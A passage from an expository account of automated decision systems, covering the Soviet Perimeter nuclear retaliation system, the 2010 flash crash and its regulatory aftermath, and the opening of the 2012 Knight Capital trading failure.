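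The launch rule is short enough to write out. Let *S* mean that someone has switched the system on, *E* that the sensors register nuclear explosions, and *C* that the lines to the General Staff still work. In a fully automatic version the order goes out whenever

*S* and *E* and not *C*.

If a person in the bunker must also agree, the rule gains one more condition, *H*.

The dispute over *H* has distracted attention from the last step. In an ordinary launch, crews at the missile sites receive the order, turn their keys and press a button. Perimeter's signal went directly to the missiles, and Blair says it could bypass the commanders in the field completely. Whatever happened in the bunker, the system took many officers out of the launch process who might have questioned an order or been slow to carry it out.

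### The exercise of November 13, 1984

On November 13, 1984, US intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test. Blair learned years later that they were part of a rehearsal of Perimeter.

The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent the activation message to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, a modified SS-20 missile. SS-20s were normally armed with nuclear warheads for targets in Europe and Asia. The command rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 intercontinental missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. The one SS-18 taking part in the exercise then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

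The exercise is good evidence that the Soviet Union could use a command rocket to launch a missile. It is much weaker evidence about the sensors, because there were no nuclear explosions that day for them to detect, and the staff must have simulated that condition or skipped it. Outside observers could not have told whether a circuit or an officer gave the order in the bunker.

### Who gave the last order

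American intelligence observed the flights of the two missiles. Most of what outsiders know about the decision in the bunker comes from interviews. The table compares the main accounts.

| Account | Who or what sends the order | Did the automatic trigger enter service? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors, with no need for anyone to push a button | Yes, but switched on only in a crisis |
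| Kataev, Central Committee adviser | Sensors, after leaders have unblocked them | Yes, by the early 1980s |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff | Not sensors | No: too dangerous and unreliable |
| Viktor Surikov, missile engineer | Sensors, in the design by his team | No: the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich, a developer of the system | The officer on duty in the bunker | No: a person had to act |
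| Blair, from interviews | An automated apparatus, with a small team for mechanical procedures | Yes |
| David Hoffman, journalist, from interviews | Three or four duty officers | No: planners considered it and dropped it |

In an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), said the duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist of three conditions. They had to check whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were dead, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they had the power to launch the command rockets.

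Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts are the hardest to reconcile. In December 1992 Korobushin told the American researcher John Hines that a system was in place that would launch every remaining missile automatically. Nine months later Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved the concept. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, then turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and Surikov said the trigger "was never realized."

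Korobushin, Surikov and Danilevich may have been describing different things, or one of them may have been wrong. Rijmenants (2010), paraphrasing an interview with Kataev, describes two ways of launching the command rockets. Leaders could fire them directly when there was no time for normal procedures, or they could unblock the sensors and let them trigger the launch. If the Soviet Union deployed the rockets and the manual route but not the sensor trigger, Surikov and Danilevich are right, and Korobushin overstated what existed. Alternatively, Surikov may have known only what happened to his own team's design.

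The number of witnesses on each side settles little because they were not independent. Hines and colleagues usually tried to question people separately so that they would not influence one another, but Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in. It lasted about an hour, and the published record is a summary from notes. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the same interviews, Hines (1995) thanks both Kataev and Surikov for helping to arrange several of them. By then the two men worked at the same institute. Hines also reports that other Soviet generals regarded Danilevich as perhaps the most credible authority on the General Staff's thinking, which gives Danilevich's denial extra weight.

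Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, leave open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational. P. D. Smith (2009), in *The dead hand*, found in the interviews the "truly terrifying" possibility that the system needed no human control. Most later accounts favor the view that a crew had the final say. Blair moved toward this view, and by 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic. Most probably, leaders switched the system on, instruments detected explosions and dead communication lines, a few officers released the launch order, and everything after that was automatic.

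It is uncertain how much the officers decided. Blair's "mechanical procedures" and Hoffman's checklist could describe the same work by the same officers. Each item on the checklist was a fact to read off an instrument, and none required the officers to judge whether retaliation was a good idea. Unlike a circuit, they could still have hesitated or refused, but they would have had few ways to check a false reading. American officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by contacting the sensor sites, whereas Perimeter's crew would have faced the decision only when their main communication lines had failed.

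### Could it let a leader wait?

Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people involved in Perimeter, thought that on balance it had made people safer. In a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), he said that the system was built "to deter the Soviet Union" from a hasty launch. He argued that a leader who believed he had ten minutes to live would be under great pressure to fire, even on a doubtful warning. If the leader could switch on Perimeter instead, he could wait to see whether anything exploded, knowing that a real attack would still bring retaliation.

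A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Let *f* be the probability that a crisis produces a convincing false alarm, *a* the probability that leaders launch on it without Perimeter, and *b* the probability that they launch on it with Perimeter. Let *m* be the probability that Perimeter itself misfires during the crisis. The risk of a mistaken war is then *fa* without the system and *fb* + *m* with it, so the system helps only if

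*m* < *f*(*a* − *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 2%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%. Without Perimeter, the risk is 0.4% per crisis. With it, the risk is 0.1% plus the chance of a misfire. On these numbers, Perimeter lowers the risk if it misfires in fewer than 0.3% of crises, or about one in 333.

That threshold is sensitive to its inputs. If Perimeter lowers the chance of a hasty launch only from 20% to 15%, the misfire rate has to stay below 0.1%. If better radars cut convincing false alarms to 0.2% per crisis, with *a* and *b* as before, the limit drops to 0.03%. Perimeter therefore makes most sense for a country with bad warning sensors and becomes harder to justify as those sensors improve. Danilevich rejected automatic triggers for a similar reason. He thought they had become unnecessary once the Soviet Union had good early warning and missiles that could launch quickly.

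#### Would leaders really have waited?

Perimeter could preserve the launch order but not the missiles. When it operates, "we can launch only the missiles which survive", said Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, in a 2018 interview translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defense policy. A leader who waited would still lose many of the silo-based missiles in a large attack, which launch on warning is meant to prevent.

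Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that another remedy, keeping fewer missiles on high alert (about 500 warheads on each side), would not reduce the risk of a launch on a false alarm, because it would do little about the vulnerability of Russia's forces to a first strike. Perimeter also leaves most of that vulnerability in place. It offers the most reassurance against an attack on Moscow by a few missiles and the least against a full-scale attack.

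Surikov's testimony also casts doubt on how reassured the leaders were. He said that truly knowledgeable Soviet officials did not believe their communications, launch equipment and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. Korobushin, who disagreed with him about much else, described forces built to fire before the warheads landed. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, an order from Moscow would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles would need 60 seconds to get ready. He was proud that this left the leadership more than ten minutes to decide. Neither account suggests that Soviet commanders planned to wait out an attack and rely on Perimeter, though a frightened leader might have welcomed that option.

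#### What could have set it off?

Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might trigger the system. Korobushin answered that it was not on and that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. This safeguard removes the risk on ordinary days but leaves it in crises, when each side is most likely to misread the other.

It also depends on what counts as a crisis. Kataev's department thought the whole of the early 1980s was one. If the General Staff had used the same standard, the system would have stayed on for years. A fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a misfire each day would use up the 0.3% allowance in about a month.

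Combining sensors offered better protection. An earthquake shakes the ground and can cut cables, but it produces no flash or radioactivity, so a system that required all of these signs would ignore it. If the system also required dead communication lines, unrelated faults would be very unlikely to trigger it. The danger is a common cause that meets several conditions at once, as with the two kinds of warning sensor in launch on warning.

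The most obvious candidate for a specification failure in Perimeter is a single real nuclear explosion near Moscow, perhaps from an accident with a Soviet weapon or a missile launched by mistake. The sensors would correctly report light, blast and radiation, and the explosion might well cut the lines to the General Staff. No component would have failed, but the designers wanted to detect an American attack and could measure only explosions and lost communications. The published conditions don't include who attacked or how many warheads exploded, yet Blair describes the response as a massive salvo. An officer with doubts would have been most valuable in this situation.

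Stopping the process would also have been difficult. The system treated silence from the General Staff as evidence that its members were dead, but they might have been alive and unable to get through. They might even have been negotiating an end to the war. Once the command rockets had sent their signal, no one could have recalled the nuclear missiles.

### The secret deterrent

American strategists had examined automatic retaliation long before Perimeter existed. In 1960 Herman Kahn, an analyst who had worked at the RAND Corporation, imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to a device that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union crossed a specified line. Kahn granted that the machine would be frightening and credible, as a deterrent should be. He rejected it mainly because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill everyone, including the people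 its owner wanted to protect.

The economist Thomas Schelling's reasoning explains the appeal of such a device. A government's threat to retaliate after its own country is in ruins is hard to believe, because retaliation would no longer achieve anything. The government can make the threat credible by giving up its ability to back down, but this commitment affects the adversary's choice only if the adversary knows about it. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on this condition, since the Soviet government has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it.

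The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when it went into service, was not told about it. Thompson offered several reasons for the silence. Soviet officials were secretive by habit and kept even their own arms negotiators uninformed. They also feared that Americans who knew about the system might find a way to disable or trick it. And if its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, the Americans did not need to know about it.

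Thompson's last reason is coherent, but it means giving up one possible benefit, because Perimeter could discourage an American strike on the Soviet leadership only if American planners knew of it. So during the 1980s, Perimeter added the danger of a misfire but did little to deter the United States. Any gain in safety had to come from making Soviet leaders more willing to wait, and neither Thompson nor the witnesses Hines interviewed about Dead Hand point to a crisis in which a leader waited because of it.

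### The American arrangements

The United States relied more on people and less on machinery than the Soviet Union did to prepare for a decapitating strike. Blair writes that predelegation let American commanders order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like those built into Perimeter. Variants of predelegation existed from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. The military also kept a command post airborne around the clock for most of the Cold War. Thompson considered the post's effect not very different from Perimeter's, except that the United States had told the Soviet Union about it.

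The United States also had command rockets. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, replaced the warheads on a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters. A crew recorded a launch order and fired the rocket, which broadcast the order to the forces below. The rocket automated only the transmission of an order that people had given, and officers in those forces still had to receive the message, check that it was genuine and carry it out.

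Each approach has its own danger. A general with predelegated authority may panic, misjudge the situation or exceed his instructions, and this becomes more likely as more people hold such authority. But he can also notice that only one bomb has gone off, or ask an ally what happened. If Perimeter's crew really made the final decision to launch, the Soviet Union had accepted a form of predelegation after all, though it gave that authority only to a few duty officers, and only after the General Staff had switched the system on and communications had failed.

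### Perimeter after the Cold War

Public statements about the system today are scarce and partly contradictory. In a newspaper article that the same defense blog summarizes, the retired Russian colonel Mikhail Timoshenko claimed that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995 at American insistence. In 2011 the serving commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that it existed and was on duty. Yesin said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved, but he did not say how it is activated or whether it has sensors.

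In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however advanced they already were, and The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its report. In the summer of 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced in response that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines. Russian politicians now use the system as a public threat, which it was not in the 1980s. Its readiness, degree of automation and rules for its crew remain unverified.

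### Proposals and pledges

In August 2019 two American defense specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, to the point where a president might be unable to respond at all. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose from responses decided in advance, and direct the forces.

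Critics objected that American submarines could already retaliate after a surprise attack, and that engineers would have almost no data from real nuclear attacks with which to train such a system. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and generally promoted military AI, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. The proposal also differed from the Soviet precedent in its title. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, whereas a system meant to respond within the shrinking warning time would have to act on sensor reports before anything exploded. It would therefore be vulnerable to the false alarms that Perimeter was supposed to make survivable.

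Governments have since begun to promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so jointly in 2022. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of its kind, but it is not a treaty, it has no means of verification, and Russia was not a party to it. The following month, a US defense law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

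The law and the resolution are about AI, which Perimeter did not need because it could run on switches, sensors and radio receivers. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever the technology, but it does not say when that decision has to be made. A leader who switches on a system like Perimeter has made a choice, possibly hours before the explosions and without knowing what they will be. The statement leaves the governments that made it to decide whether that choice counts as human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

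## How did automated trading turn one sell order into the 2010 flash crash?

Traders who hand an order to a program make their decision in advance, as a leader switching on Perimeter would have, though with much smaller stakes. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell a large position at a specified speed. US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes and regained most of it about 20 minutes later. Nobody has shown that any of the programs involved malfunctioned.

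### Futures, order books and the traders in between

The sale took place in the market for stock index futures, which are contracts whose value rises and falls with a share index. The most actively traded in the United States was the E-mini S&P 500, which follows the shares of 500 large companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, so that a gain on the contracts offsets a loss on the shares. The fund company wanted such a hedge.

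All E-mini trading happens on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic platform. Its order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A seller in a hurry accepts the highest bid first, then the next highest, and so on. The number of contracts waiting on the buy side, known as depth, therefore determines how far a given sale pushes the price down.

Market makers supply much of that depth. They buy from people who want to sell, resell soon afterward to people who want to buy, and earn the small difference in price. They avoid holding much because the price may move against them. High-frequency traders do a similar business with computers that react in thousandths of a second. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the E-mini trades of May 3 to May 6, 2010, using data that identify the accounts on both sides of each trade. It classifies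 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for about a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers had any duty to keep buying E-minis when the price fell.

In a June 2010 paper, the exchange's owner, CME Group, described algorithmic trading as needing no human intervention once the system is running, although it recommended close monitoring. Each firm's staff were therefore on the loop, but only for their own program.

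### Thirty-six minutes

Shares were falling before the fund company acted. Investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:00 p.m. Eastern time the S&P 500 was down 1.8%, according to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared for their advisers. The SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) regulates American share trading, and the CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) regulates futures.

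At 2:32 the company's program began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

High-frequency traders and market makers bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought others while selling shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the S&P 500 shares and trades like a share. These sales spread the fall from futures in Chicago to shares in New York. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

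At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME had designed it for stop orders, which become orders to sell when the price drops to a set level and can trigger one another in a chain. The safeguard acts when such a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades occur, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level.

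The five-second pause put the market into a safe state without human approval. It gave other programs time to post new bids and refill the order book, though it was too short for most people to work out what was happening. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. But the price had been falling for thirteen minutes and started rising almost as soon as trading resumed, which was probably not a coincidence.

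The pause did not cover shares, and some of those kept falling. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders with their brokers, and these reached the market when hardly anyone was bidding. Some were filled at stub quotes, which are prices that firms post without expecting anyone to accept them. Market makers in shares often had to quote both a buying and a selling price, but the rules no longer always required those prices to be reasonable, so some firms offered to buy at a cent and sell at $100,000. According to the joint report that the SEC and the CFTC published that September, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities between 2:40 and 3:00 were at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing two weeks after the crash, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that five stocks, including Apple, had traded at $100,000 (*Examining the Causes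 and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010).

The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 of these trades. They chose the 60% cutoff after the trades had taken place, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price bore the loss. Schapiro told the senators that this felt "quite arbitrary". She also said that cancelling trades discourages people from buying at very low prices, and a collapsing market needs those buyers.

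### A rule that sped itself up

On an ordinary day, the 9% rule would have produced a slow sale. The E-mini traded about 5,900 contracts a minute from May 3 to May 5, based on figures from Kirilenko and colleagues. At 9% of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the whole order would have taken two hours and twenty minutes. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that on other days the volume limit would probably have spread the sale over as much as several hours. On May 6, the program finished by 2:51, about twenty minutes after it started.

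Volume had multiplied, partly because traders were passing the same contracts around, which became known as the "hot potato" effect. A high-frequency trader who buys from the fund company and finds no outside buyer may sell to another high-frequency trader, who sells to a third. The exchange has then recorded two more trades, but the contract still has no owner who wants to keep it. If this raises volume from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the rule raises the fund company's sales from 1,800 to 9,000 contracts in the next minute, even though no new investors have arrived to buy. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kyle, concludes that the effect made the sale faster and probably increased its temporary impact on the price.

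The program's own sales also supply more contracts to pass around, which closes the circle. Suppose that unrelated trading amounts to *U* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. Volume in minute *t* is then

*V*<sub>t</sub> = *U* + 0.09*k* *V*<sub>t−1</sub>.

As long as 0.09*k* is less than 1, volume settles at *U*/(1 − 0.09*k*). The table assumes that *U* is 20,000.

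| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Volume per minute once settled | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 36,400 | 3,300 | 23 minutes |
| 9 | 105,300 | 9,500 | 8 minutes |
| 12 | Never settles | Keeps growing | Shorter still |

These numbers are illustrative, and the real value of *k* is unknown and must have changed from minute to minute. But the table shows that the rule has a threshold. Once contracts change hands more than about eleven times, each round of selling produces a larger one until the order is complete or something interrupts it. The actual sale accelerated from an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause to roughly 7,000 a minute afterwards.

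The 9% rule is a clear case of specification failure. The company presumably wanted to sell without driving the price down too far. The rule used recent volume as a stand-in for the market's capacity to absorb sales, and on most days the two go together. Gensler remarked that people normally think of higher volume as better liquidity, meaning that it is easier to trade without moving the price. But in the half hour after 2:30 on May 6, volume was ten times higher than usual while the gap between buying and selling prices widened and sell orders swamped the order book. The program kept selling at 9% of volume, as specified. A minimum price or a minimum duration would have restrained it without making the program more intelligent.

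### Arguments about the cause

When the joint report came out, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) describes a nervous market in which sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the 75,000-contract order arrived. The joint report gives a similar account but puts more weight on the order as the event that started the collapse.

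The trading records support giving the order that role. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that while the E-mini was falling, investors building up short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up long positions bought. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 in the same minutes. Without it, these investors' buying and selling would have roughly balanced, assuming the others had traded the same way. The regulators based part of their joint report on an early version of this research, so the calculation doesn't independently confirm the report.

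The program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, at a much higher rate, while the price was rising. The speed of selling therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. The crash also required a shortage of buy orders, which depended on the other traders.

#### Did high-frequency traders change their behavior?

Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price on the three days before the crash, then tested whether that relationship changed during the crash. They found no significant change while the price was falling, but they did find one for the slower market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 without reselling contracts to other buyers.

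High-frequency traders did contribute to the fall. They bought in its early minutes and then, shortly before the pause, sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, accepting other people's bids instead of waiting for buyers to accept their offers. The price dropped sharply as they sold. A trader who always sells after accumulating a few thousand contracts does little harm when an outside buyer arrives every few seconds, but makes a fall worse when none does. High-frequency programs may have adjusted some of their settings as they ran, so they were perhaps not strictly fixed-rule systems, but on this evidence they kept to their usual pattern in conditions that it did not suit.

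The data include completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they cannot show how much depth each group withdrew. According to Gensler, several large traders began to limit their involvement just before 2:45. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, because a program with no orders in the market cannot lose more money by trading. But every firm that stopped also removed bids that other sellers needed, which made the market less safe for the rest.

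#### Too many markets

Another explanation, which Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) propose in their own paper called *The Flash Crash*, is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage normally lets someone selling E-minis draw indirectly on buyers of SPY and of shares elsewhere, so without it the seller has only the bids in one market. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that prices in different venues moved out of line with each other just before the crash, and that the stocks in which this happened first were also the first to crash.

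The sequence fits Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation, but they call their evidence "suggestive", and something else, such as overloaded systems or fear, could have caused both the price gaps and the crash. Their explanation also seems to contradict the joint report, in which arbitrage worked well enough to spread the fall from futures to shares. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage spread the selling in the first minutes and broke down near the end.

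Trading in American shares was split among at least fifty venues, each with its own procedures. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but its rivals did not have to. Under a rule known as self-help, they could also stop sending orders to an exchange that seemed to respond too slowly. Schapiro listed these differences among the factors that may have made the crash worse. A precaution in one venue may have pushed orders to others that had fewer bids.

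#### The case against Sarao

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He used spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge how much buying or selling was coming. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

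The plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash, and he had used the method on many days when no crash followed. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the entire order book to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. They consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash as the government alleged, but warn that any claim about causes needs significant disclaimers. Outsiders have never seen the code of the programs that traded that day, and nobody can rerun the afternoon with one participant removed to see whether the market would still have crashed.

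Spoofing exploits programs that treat the order book as an accurate record of what people want to trade. Sarao misled such programs on May 6, and they had no way to detect that his orders were deceptive.

### Putting the brakes on

Schapiro told the senators that "we can't unplug the machines" but that circuit breakers could bring human judgment back into the market. The first reform paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price had risen or fallen 10% or more within five minutes. Unlike CME's five-second pause, this was long enough for people to look at the news, talk to each other and enter orders.

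These breakers reacted to completed trades, so one mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades outside it. If the market stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. By then, regulators had also ended stub quotes by requiring market makers to quote within a set distance of the best current price.

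#### August 24, 2015

The first serious test came on August 24, 2015, according to Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), who wrote for BlackRock, a large issuer of ETFs. Share prices in China had plunged overnight. Before the US stock market opened, the E-mini fell by 5%, the most its rules allowed, and its trading stopped from 9:25 to 9:30, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). SPY opened 5.2% down, fell to a low of 7.8% down within five minutes, and had risen above its opening price by 9:40, according to the text of the SEC's study in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

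The new safeguards halted trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly ETFs. Those products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

ETFs were vulnerable because their prices depend on arbitrage. If a fund trades for less than the shares it holds, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. On August 24, the NYSE's own safeguards for violent openings delayed trading in nearly half of the underlying shares on the exchange, and halts interrupted many others later. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016), an issuer's account, says the repeated halts delayed agreement on what the shares were worth. It says the company's fund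 of Japanese shares, by contrast, traded in an orderly way although the Tokyo market was closed, because traders could start from a clear set of closing prices.

WisdomTree had an interest in blaming the exchanges instead of the funds. The halts cannot be the whole explanation, because an ETF tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on schedule, according to InvestmentNews. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC study by Gerig and Murphy, attributes the pauses to a surge in trading and a simultaneous withdrawal of liquidity, much the same combination as in 2010. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to be halted.

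The timing of the halts is stronger evidence against them. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows, which means the safeguard was holding back a recovery. Engineers would call many of these halts spurious trips, which are shutdowns by a safety system when there is no danger.

The way the rules set the band helps explain this. According to Global X, another ETF issuer, the first reference price of the day could be the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. Suppose a fund closed at $100 and its shares are still worth $95, but the best opening bid is $60 and the best offer is $80. The midpoint is $70, so with a 20% band the fund can trade only between $56 and $84. As its price recovers toward $95, it hits the upper limit and trading stops for five minutes. The exchanges later made the previous day's closing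 price the reference, which in this example puts $95 well inside the band. They also standardized reopenings after a halt. The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* had recommended longer halts when buy and sell orders were still out of balance, and adjustments to the wider bands used at the open so that prices could recover more smoothly.

The reforms prevented the worst of what happened in 2010. With stub quotes gone and price bands in force for most of the day, it was almost impossible for a $40 share to trade at a cent a moment later. But the reforms also added automatic rules to the market, and on August 24 those rules interacted in a way their designers had not intended.

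#### Later crashes and later halts

Sudden crashes have also happened in markets that the share-trading rules don't cover. US Treasury bond prices swung sharply on October 15, 2014, without any obvious news. The pound fell by several percent against the dollar within minutes on October 7, 2016. Central bankers who investigated thought an automatic pause in sterling futures trading had worsened the pound's fall, because dealers in other markets used the futures price as a guide and withdrew when it disappeared.

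In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors who saw the first limit approaching rushed to sell before trading stopped, and they rushed even more after the first pause. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it.

The American market-wide circuit breaker did not trip on May 6, 2010, but it did in March 2020, when it stopped share trading for fifteen minutes on four days as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time without a collapse like that of 2010. A pause can give buyers time to arrive, but prices kept falling on some of those days because the pandemic had made companies worth less.

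The safeguards can also fail. In June 2024 a software fault in the system that publishes the limit up-limit down bands led to trading halts in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value. The NYSE cancelled the erroneous trades. In October 2025 crypto exchanges, which have no common circuit breaker, automatically closed out billions of dollars of bets made with borrowed money within hours, and each forced sale lowered prices further, which triggered more sales.

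### Ordinary days

On most days, which are uneventful, automation has probably made trading cheaper. The best-known evidence comes from Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, who studied a change at the NYSE in 2003. The exchange began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having clerks update them, which made algorithmic trading easier. It introduced the change for different stocks at different times, so they could compare stocks that already had the new system with stocks that didn't yet. For large companies, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed and the quotes became more informative. This comparison makes it unlikely that a general market trend explains the result. But prices were mostly rising in that period, and they left open whether the benefits would hold in a falling market.

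High-frequency trading also has drawbacks on calm days. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the last hundred E-minis traded before each rise in the best selling price. High-frequency traders normally made 34% of purchases from waiting offers, but 58% of those among these last hundred contracts. They seem to have been taking offers that slower traders had not had time to withdraw. Slower market makers who expect this may demand a wider margin, and firms have a reason to spend money on being faster than each other.

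The spread of automated trading is weak evidence of its quality, because firms adopt it for their own profit, which may or may not help the people they trade with. A CFTC staff update on automated trading in futures (2019) found that the automated share of E-mini S&P 500 trading had kept rising, even though total volume in the contract had fallen since the previous two-year period. Trading in the E-mini Nasdaq 100 became more manual while its volume rose from 134 million contracts to 176 million.

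Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme price movements in Nasdaq stocks. They found that high-frequency traders on average dampened a sharp movement in a single stock by trading against it, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several stocks moved sharply at once. An investor who wants to sell is therefore likely to find automated buyers when one stock falls, but much less likely to find them when the whole market does.

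## Why could Knight Capital not stop its own trading system?

No firm could have switched off the whole market during the flash crash. The failure at Knight Capital two years later looks easier to control, because it involved one firm's program, which the firm's own staff were free to turn off. On August 1, 2012, the program made unwanted stock trades for about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million.

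Knight was one of the largest intermediaries in American shares, handling about a tenth of all trading. Many of its orders came from small investors through their brokers. The most detailed account of the accident is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

### A function nobody had used since 2003

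The faulty program was an order router called SMARS. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence so that another application could use it, and nobody retested Power Peg afterward. Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

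In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved the program on July 3, and it was due to start on August 1. Knight wrote new router code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

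From July 27 Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages normally exposes a fault on a few machines first, but here there were presumably no eligible orders to reveal the fault until the exchange's program began.

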